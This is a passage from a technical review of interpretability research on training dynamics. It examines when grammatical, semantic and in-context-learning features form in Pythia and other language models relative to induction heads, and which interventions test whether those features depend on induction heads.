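The study also trained probes on seven tasks, including identifying parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names of people and places, and sentiment. The probes improved rapidly from about step 1,000 to step 10,000 at every model size. This was true for both grammatical and semantic tasks, so the results don't clearly show that models learn meaning later than grammar.

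Model size had a larger effect on how much the models learned than on when they learned it. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how compactly a probe could describe the labels given the model's activations. The final values for grammar were similar at all sizes, but models above 100 million parameters did better on meaning by 5 to 10 percentage points. Small models also lost some ability between steps 10,000 and 100,000, when question-answering accuracy dropped at every size except 410 million. A feature can therefore form at the same time in two models but last only in the larger one.

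These dates are approximate. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers tested no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 3,000, or between 3,000 and 13,000. They linked the change at step 1,000 to induction heads by comparing it with Olsson and colleagues' date, not by measuring the heads in these runs. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers with spikes in their loss, so a study of only one of those runs could have been misleading.

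### An effect of size on previous-token heads

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used nine seeds at four of these sizes to study previous-token attention. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens, he computed the average attention to the token just before:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1).$$

The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott took the highest-scoring head in each model at each checkpoint and fitted one smooth curve to all the models. The curve's only input was the logarithm of the training step, and it explained 95 percent of the variance. It implies that previous-token attention emerges between steps 512 and 2,000.

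In larger models, previous-token attention began earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. If induction heads start at the same time at every size, previous-token heads must precede them by slightly more in larger models.

Part of this effect may come from scoring each model by its best head. Larger models have more heads, so their best head is likely to score higher even if their heads in general are no better at attending to the previous token. Comparing the best head in a small model with the best of an equal number of heads drawn at random from a large model would help to separate these explanations.

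### Distances from the landmark

The table covers features whose timing is known in at least two sizes of Pythia. Each ratio is the feature's token count divided by 0.82 billion, the predicted onset of induction heads. The ratios don't appear in any of the studies.

| What forms | Pythia sizes | Source | Tokens (billions) | Ratio to the landmark (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic attention structure | 70M–410M | Aoyama and Wilcox | 0.54 | 0.7 |
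| Main rise in BLiMP accuracy (start) | 70M–410M | Aoyama and Wilcox | just over 0.54 | just over 0.7 |
| Gender agreement (start) | 14M–410M | van der Wal and colleagues | 0.2–2.1 | 0.3–2.6 |
| Previous-token attention | 14M–410M | Trott | 1.1–4.2 | 1.3–5.1 |
| Reorganisation of the output matrix | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | He and colleagues | 1.1–3.4 | 1.3–4.1 |
| Most crosscoder features (start) | 160M, 6.9B | Ge and colleagues | about 2.1 | 2.6 |
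| Grammar and meaning in probes (start) | 14M–410M | van der Wal and colleagues | about 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Successor heads | up to 2.8B | Tigges and colleagues | soon after 2 | 2.4 or slightly more |
| Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | up to 2.8B | Tigges and colleagues | 2–8 | 2.4–9.8 |
| Function vector heads | 70M–6.9B | Yin and Steinhardt | about 34 | 41 |

The ranges mostly reflect uncertainty about dates, not differences between sizes. Most of the studies give one date or range for all their models, so the table can't show whether a ratio changes gradually with size. It does show that, at the sizes studied, syntactic attention precedes the general rise in features and function vector heads come much later. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* also reports that n-gram phases occur in the same order in models from 14 million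 to 12 billion parameters.

Small ratios can mislead because the studies date features differently. Previous-token heads have a ratio above 1, even though induction heads depend on them and so can't actually form first. This is because the landmark's date marks the first bend in a curve, whereas Trott dates a visible rise. Dividing instead by 2.1 billion tokens, the point at which induction heads are plainly visible, would lower every ratio by a factor of about 2.6. Most features in the table would then fall at or near the landmark, but function vector heads would still have a ratio of 16.

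### Steps, tokens, share of training and loss

Whether the landmark is early or late in one model compared with another depends on the unit of time. These are the formula's predictions for its two worked cases, assuming that the small model trains on 1 billion tokens in total:

| Unit | Pythia | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 390 | 2,800 |
| Tokens | 820 million | 46 million |
| Share of training | 0.3% | 4.6% |

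Induction heads form 18 times later in Pythia when measured in tokens, but seven times earlier in steps and 17 times earlier as a share of training. The share is the least useful unit because it depends on when the developers stop training. Training Pythia for twice as long would halve the share but change little about the first 400 steps.

All Pythia model sizes train on the same number of tokens per step and the same total, so it doesn't matter whether they are compared by steps, tokens or share of training. For runs with different setups, it is safer to compare the ratio of the time a feature forms to the time induction heads form than to compare the times themselves, because that ratio is the same in all three units as long as each run keeps its batch size constant.

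Timing features by loss instead of token count can make them appear later in larger models. Larger models generally reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so a feature that forms at the same token count in two models will usually form at a lower loss in the larger one. This difference in loss is probably small when induction heads form, since models of all sizes still rely heavily on word frequencies and common pairs at that point, but it should be larger for function vector heads. Loss is also awkward for timing induction heads because the heads themselves lower it, and losses aren't directly comparable between models with different tokenizers.

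Aoyama and colleagues propose measuring training in token-weighted updates. After $U$ updates with batch size $B$ and context length $C$, a run's total is $U B^{0.37} C^{0.62}$. Induction heads begin to form when this total reaches about 574,000, whatever the batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether other features also appear at fixed totals, though an earlier study found that batch size had a similar effect on syntactic attention.

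In the crosscoder results, most features began to rise at 2.6 times the predicted onset of induction heads in Pythia but at 1.3 times in GPT-2. The dates behind these ratios are too rough for the difference to be strong evidence. If it is real, though, the timing of features relative to induction heads depends on the training setup, even where it doesn't depend on model size.

### What Pythia's sizes have in common

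Agreement between the eight sizes of Pythia is weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations, because the models share much of their training setup as well as an architecture. The original models were all trained on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size and context length, for 143,000 steps, and their warm-up ends at the same step. Any of these shared conditions could make features appear at the same time at every size.

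The Pythia models all use the same batch size and context length, so the formula implies that induction heads form at the same point in training in each of them. Comparing the models therefore tests only whether size makes an additional difference. No such formula exists for other features, so a researcher could mistake an effect of the shared warm-up, for example, for a general fact about transformers.

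Tigges and colleagues also raise the possibility that the shared timing may partly reflect the training data. According to one theory of scaling, models learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. All the Pythia models train on the same text, so they would learn the same skills at similar times.

The extra runs by van der Wal and colleagues rule out a peculiar batch near step 1,000 as the cause, because the change occurs there even when the documents are in a different order. But these runs keep the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and training text. Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE has the opposite limitation, since it varies the training setup but not the size.

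A better test would be to train models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, each at two batch sizes, and save checkpoints every 50 million tokens up to 5 billion. Measuring induction heads, syntactic attention and agreement in all four models would show whether the gaps between when they appear stay the same when induction heads form earlier or later. Each run would use less than 2 percent as much text as a full Pythia run.

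### Above 12 billion parameters

Evidence becomes scarce well before 12 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model with repeated training runs has 410 million parameters, the largest in the circuit analysis by Tigges and colleagues has 2.8 billion, and the largest used for the formula has 6.9 billion. There are data on task performance and n-grams for Pythia 12B. The 13-billion-parameter model studied by Olsson and colleagues has too few checkpoints to date features precisely.

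Aoyama and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger models, since they saw no effect of size over two orders of magnitude. However, developers of large models often use bigger batches and longer contexts, where the formula already fits less well, and this may be a greater difficulty than size.

A hypothetical run with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each batch would process about 17 million tokens per step. The formula predicts the onset of induction heads at 2.1 billion tokens, which is only step 128. The true onset would probably be later, because the learning rate might still be a small fraction of its maximum at that point, and the experiments with batch sizes of 128 and 512 suggest that increasing the batch size further saves few steps. A run that changes its batch size partway through would need a different formula.

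The second assumption is even less certain at this scale. No study covered here tracks grammatical features, function vector heads and induction heads together through early training in a model with more than 12 billion parameters. Testing whether they form in the same order would require several large models with checkpoints from the first few billion tokens, ideally trained at two or more batch sizes.

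## Do other features depend on induction heads?

Syntactic attention, agreement across a distracting noun and most crosscoder features all form close to the phase change, which could have three explanations. The features may need induction heads, because they use the heads' output or develop from the heads themselves. They may share a cause with induction heads, such as the model learning to combine its layers. Or they may form at the same time only because of the training schedule, for example because the learning rate is near its maximum during the phase change.

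In an ordinary training run, all three look alike. They differ in what should happen to the feature when researchers change the run:

| Change to the run | The feature needs induction heads | The two share a cause | The schedule explains the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only induction heads form earlier or later | Feature moves with them | Feature stays put | Feature stays put |
| Only induction heads fail to form | Feature weakens or never forms | Feature forms as usual | Feature forms as usual |
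| The shared cause comes earlier or later | Feature moves with the heads | Feature moves with the heads | Feature stays put |
| Only the learning-rate schedule changes | Feature moves only if the heads do | Feature moves only if the shared cause does | Feature moves even if the heads don't |

Few interventions affect induction heads alone, so a typical result rules out only one of three explanations. A feature might also need induction heads while it forms but not afterwards. Removing heads from a finished model can't reveal this dependence, so the most useful experiments are interventions during training.

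### Induction in a single layer

Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer so that induction no longer required two layers. In their "smeared-key" models, each head $h$ mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h.$$

The model learns $\alpha^h$ during training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When this value is near 0, the head matches its query against the token before each position, so it can find the token that came after A without a previous-token head.

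With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly do, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. These results matched the prediction for induction heads as the single main mechanism. If they were only one of several major contributors, some of the improvement might still have happened at its usual time.

The in-context learning score also jumps in one-layer models with smeared keys, which have no second attention layer to combine with the first. The jump therefore requires access to the previous token, which induction needs, but not composition between attention layers. This counts against a shared cause behind induction heads and the jump, at least for this score in small models. However, smeared keys make the previous token available for any purpose, including learning trigrams, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate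 induction. Olsson and colleagues also caution that larger models may have further mechanisms that the experiment wouldn't reveal.

Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminates almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This also suggests that in-context learning depends on induction heads. The study has no such results for its full-scale models.

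None of this involved grammar. Scoring smeared-key models on BLiMP would show whether grammatical accuracy also improves earlier when induction heads do.

### Moving the landmark with batches and data

Aoyama and Wilcox found that changing the batch size shifts the timing of both induction heads and syntactic attention. This doesn't show that syntactic attention depends on induction heads, because the two would also shift together if they shared a common cause.

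In Pythia, syntactic attention crosses its threshold before induction begins, so it can't need induction heads to form. Both probably depend on something more basic, such as the number and quality of the updates so far. Previous-token heads may also contribute to both.

Changing the training text is a more selective way to intervene. When Aoyama and colleagues selected natural text so that only 30 percent of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, no induction heads emerged. They then trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying two properties. Frequency, $P_A$, is how often a token A returns after an earlier A B, and reliability, $P_B$, is how often B follows it again. Induction heads form roughly above the boundary

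$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, B must follow A about 89 percent of the time if A returns at 1 percent of positions, but only about 20 percent of the time if A returns at 50 percent of positions. Induction heads are thus more sensitive to how reliably B follows A than to how often A returns.

The artificial text came from a table of which token follows which, so it contained no grammar beyond adjacent pairs. The selected natural text contained grammar, so the model trained on it is a good candidate for testing whether syntactic attention forms without induction heads, but the paper reports only on induction.

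Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, gave individual tokens more or less weight in the training of a 3-million-parameter model. They started from a matrix of susceptibilities, $\chi$, which records how a small increase in the weight of each kind of data would affect each attention head. Inverting the relationship gives the smallest change in the data, $dh$, that should produce a desired change in the heads, $d\mu$:

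$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a form of inverse that works for matrices that aren't square. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made it form sooner. Giving them less weight delayed it or prevented it altogether.

Similar interventions stunted the fin formed by spacing tokens on the small model's token map, and made a similar fin grow for delimiters. Structures other than induction therefore respond to data chosen to target them. Wang and Murfet treat these interventions as sanity checks, and the results don't establish that the spacing structure is independent of induction.

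The effect of extra repetition depends on when in training it is applied. In an experiment in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), giving induction tokens more weight early in training delayed induction heads or disrupted them completely. Doing so between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made them form faster. Something else may need to be in place before repetition becomes useful, though the experiment doesn't identify what.

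The particular text a model sees while induction heads are forming matters less. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a run in which the heads emerged between steps 1,400 and 1,500. Training examples that strongly promoted induction worked about equally well in this window whether they came from earlier or later in the run, and the heads kept developing even when 95 percent of the window's examples were masked. A few unusual batches are therefore unlikely to explain why induction heads and other features emerge at the same time.

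### Holding parts of the circuit in place

Olsson and colleagues suggested learning to compose layers as the shared cause. This would be easier to assess if we knew which part of the induction circuit determines when the circuit forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* investigates this in small two-layer transformers trained to label images from examples. It uses clamping, which means fixing some of a network's activations at chosen values throughout training while the network learns the rest.

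The researchers gave the network a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start, but it still went through an abrupt phase change much like the original. When they also supplied the output of the previous-token head, the change became sharper, lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly only when the network had one part of the circuit left to learn.

They concluded that the phase change comes from three parts interacting: bringing information forward from the previous token, matching the current token against it, and copying the answer to the output. A toy model shows why this would be abrupt. Suppose that three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ must learn target values (marked with a star), but only their product affects the loss:

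$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2.$$

The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors, so all three change slowly while they are small and speed one another up as they grow. Any feature built from several such parts could appear abruptly for the same reason, so a sudden rise near the landmark isn't evidence of a connection with induction heads.

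The parts of the circuit also respond to different properties of the data. Adding image classes slowed the matching part, adding labels slowed the copying part, and either addition delayed the phase change. Copying to the output can therefore delay the whole circuit, even though it doesn't require combining two attention layers. This suggests testing the shared-cause explanation with data that makes only copying harder. Induction heads would then form later, but a feature that shared only the previous-token heads should keep its original timing.

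Nobody appears to have used clamping to track how a language model learns grammar during training. The labelling task is also much simpler than ordinary text, so a model trained on text may not divide the process into exactly the same subcircuits.

### Suppressing copying and syntactic attention

Aoyama and Wilcox tried to prevent the phase change in two-layer language models by adding a penalty to the loss. One version penalised attention between grammatically related words, following the method Chen and colleagues used on BERT. The other penalised the attention pattern of an induction head:

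$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\sum_i\ \sum_{x_j\in PM(x_i)}A(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight, and $PM(x_i)$ contains the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The researchers computed this penalty on repeated random sequences because it is unclear which repetitions in natural text encourage induction heads. They tried each penalty at two strengths, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$.

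Both penalties worked as intended. Under the stronger syntactic penalty, the attachment score hardly ever rose, and under the weaker one it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. After 16 to 64 million tokens, BLiMP accuracy was highest without the syntactic penalty and lowest under the stronger one. At either strength, the copying penalty kept the best prefix-matching score near zero and made the in-context learning score lower than it was without the penalty.

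The copying-penalised models also had a large dip in their in-context learning score at around 64 million tokens, when induction heads form in the ordinary model. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that copying began to emerge and briefly raised the penalty. If so, the models were under pressure to form induction heads at the usual time, even though the heads never became established.

The most direct test of dependence would measure syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy in the models that couldn't copy. Aoyama and Wilcox trained those models but reported the attachment score and BLiMP only under the syntactic penalty, and prefix matching and in-context learning only under the copying penalty. Their results therefore link syntactic attention to grammar, and induction to in-context learning, but leave open whether suppressing copying affects syntactic attention.

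The missing comparison would need some care because a model can easily distinguish random tokens from prose. It might avoid the penalty by copying less on random tokens while still copying in ordinary text. The lower in-context learning scores suggest that copying in ordinary text suffered too, but a prefix-matching score near zero doesn't guarantee that it disappeared.

### The fit to human reading times

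Aoyama and Wilcox designed these experiments to explain a change in how well models predict human reading. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, and people tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly. The researchers measured the fit as the improvement in a regression's log-likelihood ($LL$) when surprisal joins word length and frequency as a predictor of reading times:

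$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without surprisal}}.$$

In Pythia, this fit peaks at about 2 billion tokens and then declines, even as the model gets better at predicting text. An earlier study had proposed that 2 billion tokens was itself the turning point. Aoyama and Wilcox varied the batch size, which moved the phase change to very different token counts. The peak moved with it on three of the four reading datasets. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking dataset with known errors.

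Induction heads can't be necessary for the decline, because the fit also peaked and then declined in a one-layer model, which can't form them. This didn't happen in a model with no attention layers. Induction heads might still contribute to the decline in deeper models. Since the peak follows the landmark across batch sizes even though the decline doesn't require induction heads, a feature that shifts with the landmark is only weak evidence that the feature depends on them.

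To look for the heads responsible, the researchers removed each head in turn from five models at five checkpoints. They checked whether removing heads with high syntactic or prefix-matching scores improved the fit more than removing others. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing heads with higher prefix-matching scores tended to help more on one set of reading data, with a correlation of 0.7 between score and improvement. But the overall pattern was inconsistent. Prefix-matching scores generally correlated positively with improvement in Pythia and negatively in the GPT-2-style models, and syntactic scores showed the reverse.

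According to the paper, none of the 200 correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold for each test as the number of tests grows. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.7. Across 48 heads, the usual test would give it a p-value far below one in a million, well under the corrected threshold of 0.00025. The reversal between model families is a better reason to doubt that particular heads cause the decline.

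Removing one head at a time can also miss heads that do the same job. In the labelling task, the strongest induction head alone could reach 98 percent accuracy, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the weaker heads made up for it.

Suppression during training had a clearer effect. Models with the syntactic penalty generally fitted reading times better at the end of training than the unpenalised model. On one dataset, Natural Stories, their fit levelled off or kept improving instead of declining as it normally would. The copying penalty gave mixed results, with a worse fit on MECO at both strengths and on Natural Stories at the lower strength. In many models with either penalty, the fit still declined, but by less, and Aoyama and Wilcox call their findings on the cause of the decline somewhat inconclusive. The syntactic penalty's larger effect suggests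 that the decline has more to do with syntactic attention, or something that forms alongside it, than with copying.

### Training without a reward for copying

The best evidence about tasks comes from Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings and training text for 19,900 steps. One trained normally. The other used a method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the loss if an induction head could have predicted it. The omitted positions are

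$$\mathcal M = \{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}.$$

When "New York" appears a second time in a passage, for example, HAPAX training leaves the prediction of "York" out of the loss. This rule excluded 31.7 percent of tokens. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model completed repeated random sequences with 13.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model. A control that excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5 percent, so the drop in copying accuracy wasn't simply due to training on fewer tokens.

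The HAPAX model developed fewer and weaker induction heads and didn't go through the usual phase change. It could still do tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt, such as giving Egypt's capital after examples for other countries. These are its average accuracies, in percent, on 34 such tasks, each with five examples:

| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6 | 19.5 |
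| No example has the same answer as the question | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With standard prompts, one of the examples sometimes has the same answer as the query, and the ordinary model benefits by copying it. When none of the examples has that answer, the HAPAX model does better than the ordinary one, and the two begin to improve at similar points in training. Function vector heads and concept heads also form in the HAPAX model, and its performance still depends on the function vector heads. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

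This is fairly strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't depend on a normal phase change. It also weakens Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that induction is a stepping stone to function vector heads. Many function vector heads may well start out as induction heads in an ordinary run, but they can still form when there are far fewer strong induction heads.

The experiment doesn't rule out dependence on a small amount of induction. By the end of training, the HAPAX model copied random sequences about a third as accurately as the ordinary model. A stricter version, which also left out near-matches such as the same word with and without a leading space, reduced copying by 89 percent. When no example shared the answer, 26 tasks showed a clear difference between the stricter version and the ordinary model, and the stricter version still did better on 16 of them. With standard prompts, it did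 worse on most tasks.

HAPAX also doesn't rule out a shared cause. Repeating an earlier continuation would be wrong at every position that still counts towards the loss, so training rewards the model for avoiding repetition. A head could help by finding the earlier continuation and lowering its probability, which requires the same matching across layers as induction. Training with HAPAX may therefore still reward the composition that copying relies on, even though it removes the reward for copying itself.

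Şahin and colleagues also calculated the in-context learning score using only positions where copying couldn't help. At these positions, the ordinary model's score showed no sudden improvement and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. If learning to compose layers had set off many useful mechanisms at once, we might expect a jump here too. But the score compares only early and late positions in a long text, so a shared cause could still affect grammar within short sentences without changing the score.

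### Which explanation fits which feature

| What forms | Explanation the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the in-context learning score | Needs induction heads | Strong in small models, fairly strong at 1 billion parameters |
| Word frequencies and n-grams | Doesn't need induction heads | Strong |
| Syntactic attention | Shared cause | Moderate against dependence, weak for any particular cause |
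| Agreement and similar grammar | Shared cause, probably involving syntactic attention | Weak |
| Most crosscoder features | Shared cause or schedule | Undecided |
| Function vector and concept heads | Don't need strong induction heads | Fairly strong |
| Attention sinks | None | No direct test |

For n-grams, the clearest evidence comes from Michaelov and colleagues, whose Mamba and RWKV models went through the same phases as transformers even though they have no induction heads. The phases therefore don't require induction heads, but they may still require copying, which these models might learn in some other way.

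The evidence that induction heads and grammatical ability share a cause is mostly indirect. The sentences in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, contain little to copy, and the syntactic penalty lowers accuracy on them. In Pythia, the learning-rate warm-up could also explain when grammatical agreement emerges.

Most attention sinks can't have developed from induction heads, because Xu found far more sinks than induction heads in each model. It is unknown whether sinks would spread at the same time in a model that never learned to copy.

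The HAPAX runs could settle several of these cases. Şahin and colleagues saved checkpoints every 100 steps, including at steps missing from Pythia's public checkpoints, and have released model checkpoints. Researchers could use the early ones to compare syntactic attention, agreement and attention sinks in the ordinary and HAPAX models. A crosscoder fitted to both runs would show whether most features still begin to rise near step 1,000 when copying is weak. If they do, those features are unlikely to depend on strong induction heads, and two more runs with different warm-up lengths could show whether the timing comes from a shared cause or from the learning-rate schedule.
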